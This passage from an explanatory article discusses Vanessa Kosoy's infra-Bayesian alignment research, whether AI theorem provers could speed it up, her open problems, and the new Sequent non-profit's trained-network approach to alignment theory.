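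A deliberate slowdown in AI development would give the theory more time, and some people would count that possibility in the programme's favour. The theory's value would then depend on governments and companies agreeing to wait, which nobody in Kosoy's group has any influence over.

### What cheap proofs change

Participants in an older forum dispute used infra-Bayesianism to discuss how far AI could speed up alignment research. One thought a specialized AI could help only as much as random mathematicians could, by proving theorems and solving problems it was given, because it would not understand the goals of the research. This participant also thought any system that could do the hardest kind of thinking would already be dangerous. Another answered that people can often check work faster than they can produce it, and expected developers to be able to use AI researchers of roughly human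 ability safely, with monitoring and other precautions that already existed.

AI has since become far better at proofs than the first participant allowed for, and now proves major conjectures that had long been open. Several of Kosoy's open problems need only a proof, but others are not yet stated precisely enough for anyone to attempt one.

| Open problem | What a solution would look like |
|---|---|
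| Close the gap between the upper and lower regret bounds for robust decisions | A proof that a computer can check |
| Find a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √T for robust decision processes, or show that none exists | A proof that a computer can check |
| Find a prior over laws that is both rich and tractable | A proof of tractability, and a judgment about what counts as rich |
| Prove regret bounds for physicalist agents | A suitable definition of regret first, then a proof |
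| Show that the bridge transform correctly identifies which programs are running | An argument that people find convincing, since there is no agreed statement to prove |

The scarce skill in this work is deciding what to prove. For example, Kosoy and Appel proved a theorem about the monotonicity principle, under which suffering could never make a world worse. A proof checker would have accepted the theorem, but someone had to compare it with what people care about to see that the definitions needed to change. The fix came out more than three years later.

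Automated proofs could still speed up this kind of work. Each time Kosoy considers a new definition, she has to work out what follows from it, and an AI that could do this overnight would let her discard bad definitions sooner. Benson-Tilsen doubts that language models can originate ideas, which implies a limit to how much they could help. Their success at proving conjectures that people have already stated doesn't settle whether he is right.

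CORAL does not appear to have announced any use of AI provers. In her Manifund request, Kosoy budgeted for salary, employment costs, overheads and travel, but not for computing. If the group does not use provers, it is probably spending more than it needs to on the problems in the first two rows of the table. Using them would not necessarily help it finish in time, though, because the same systems help companies develop more capable AI, so the time available may shrink as fast as the work speeds up.

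### A larger bet on trained networks

Funders who want alignment theory can now also support work that starts from trained networks. In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team joined with Timaeus, a start-up that studies how networks develop during training, to form a non-profit called Sequent. Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 461* that Sequent wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within a couple of years and $100–150 million in initial funding. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies whose approach to alignment Sequent criticizes as reactive. CORAL's $400,000 a year is less than half a percent of Sequent's initial funding target.

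Like Kosoy, Sequent's founders would like a theoretical proof that a superintelligence was safe before anyone built it, but they expect to have to settle for much less. They aim to find principled reasons to believe that a system which behaves well in tests will keep behaving well on long tasks in the world, where nobody can easily control it. They plan to combine several kinds of theory. For example, learning theory might identify what developers can adjust during training, and research on scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors) might show how far to adjust it. UK AISI similarly describes its own work on learning theory as a search for "levers of control".

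Researchers who work this way can try an idea on an existing model and may learn within months that it is wrong. Kosoy's group has no such test for most of its theory, so it can spend years building on a mistaken definition. But what Sequent learns from today's networks may not hold for a very different kind of AI, while a theorem about agents in general would still apply. In June, Sequent had published targets and plans but no results, so its much larger budget is not yet evidence that its approach works better.

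According to Clark, Sequent also intends to collaborate with other organizations on theories it does not pursue itself, so it may not have to compete with CORAL for money. But both organizations need people who are good at mathematics and willing to work on alignment, and Kosoy has spent years looking for one more such person.
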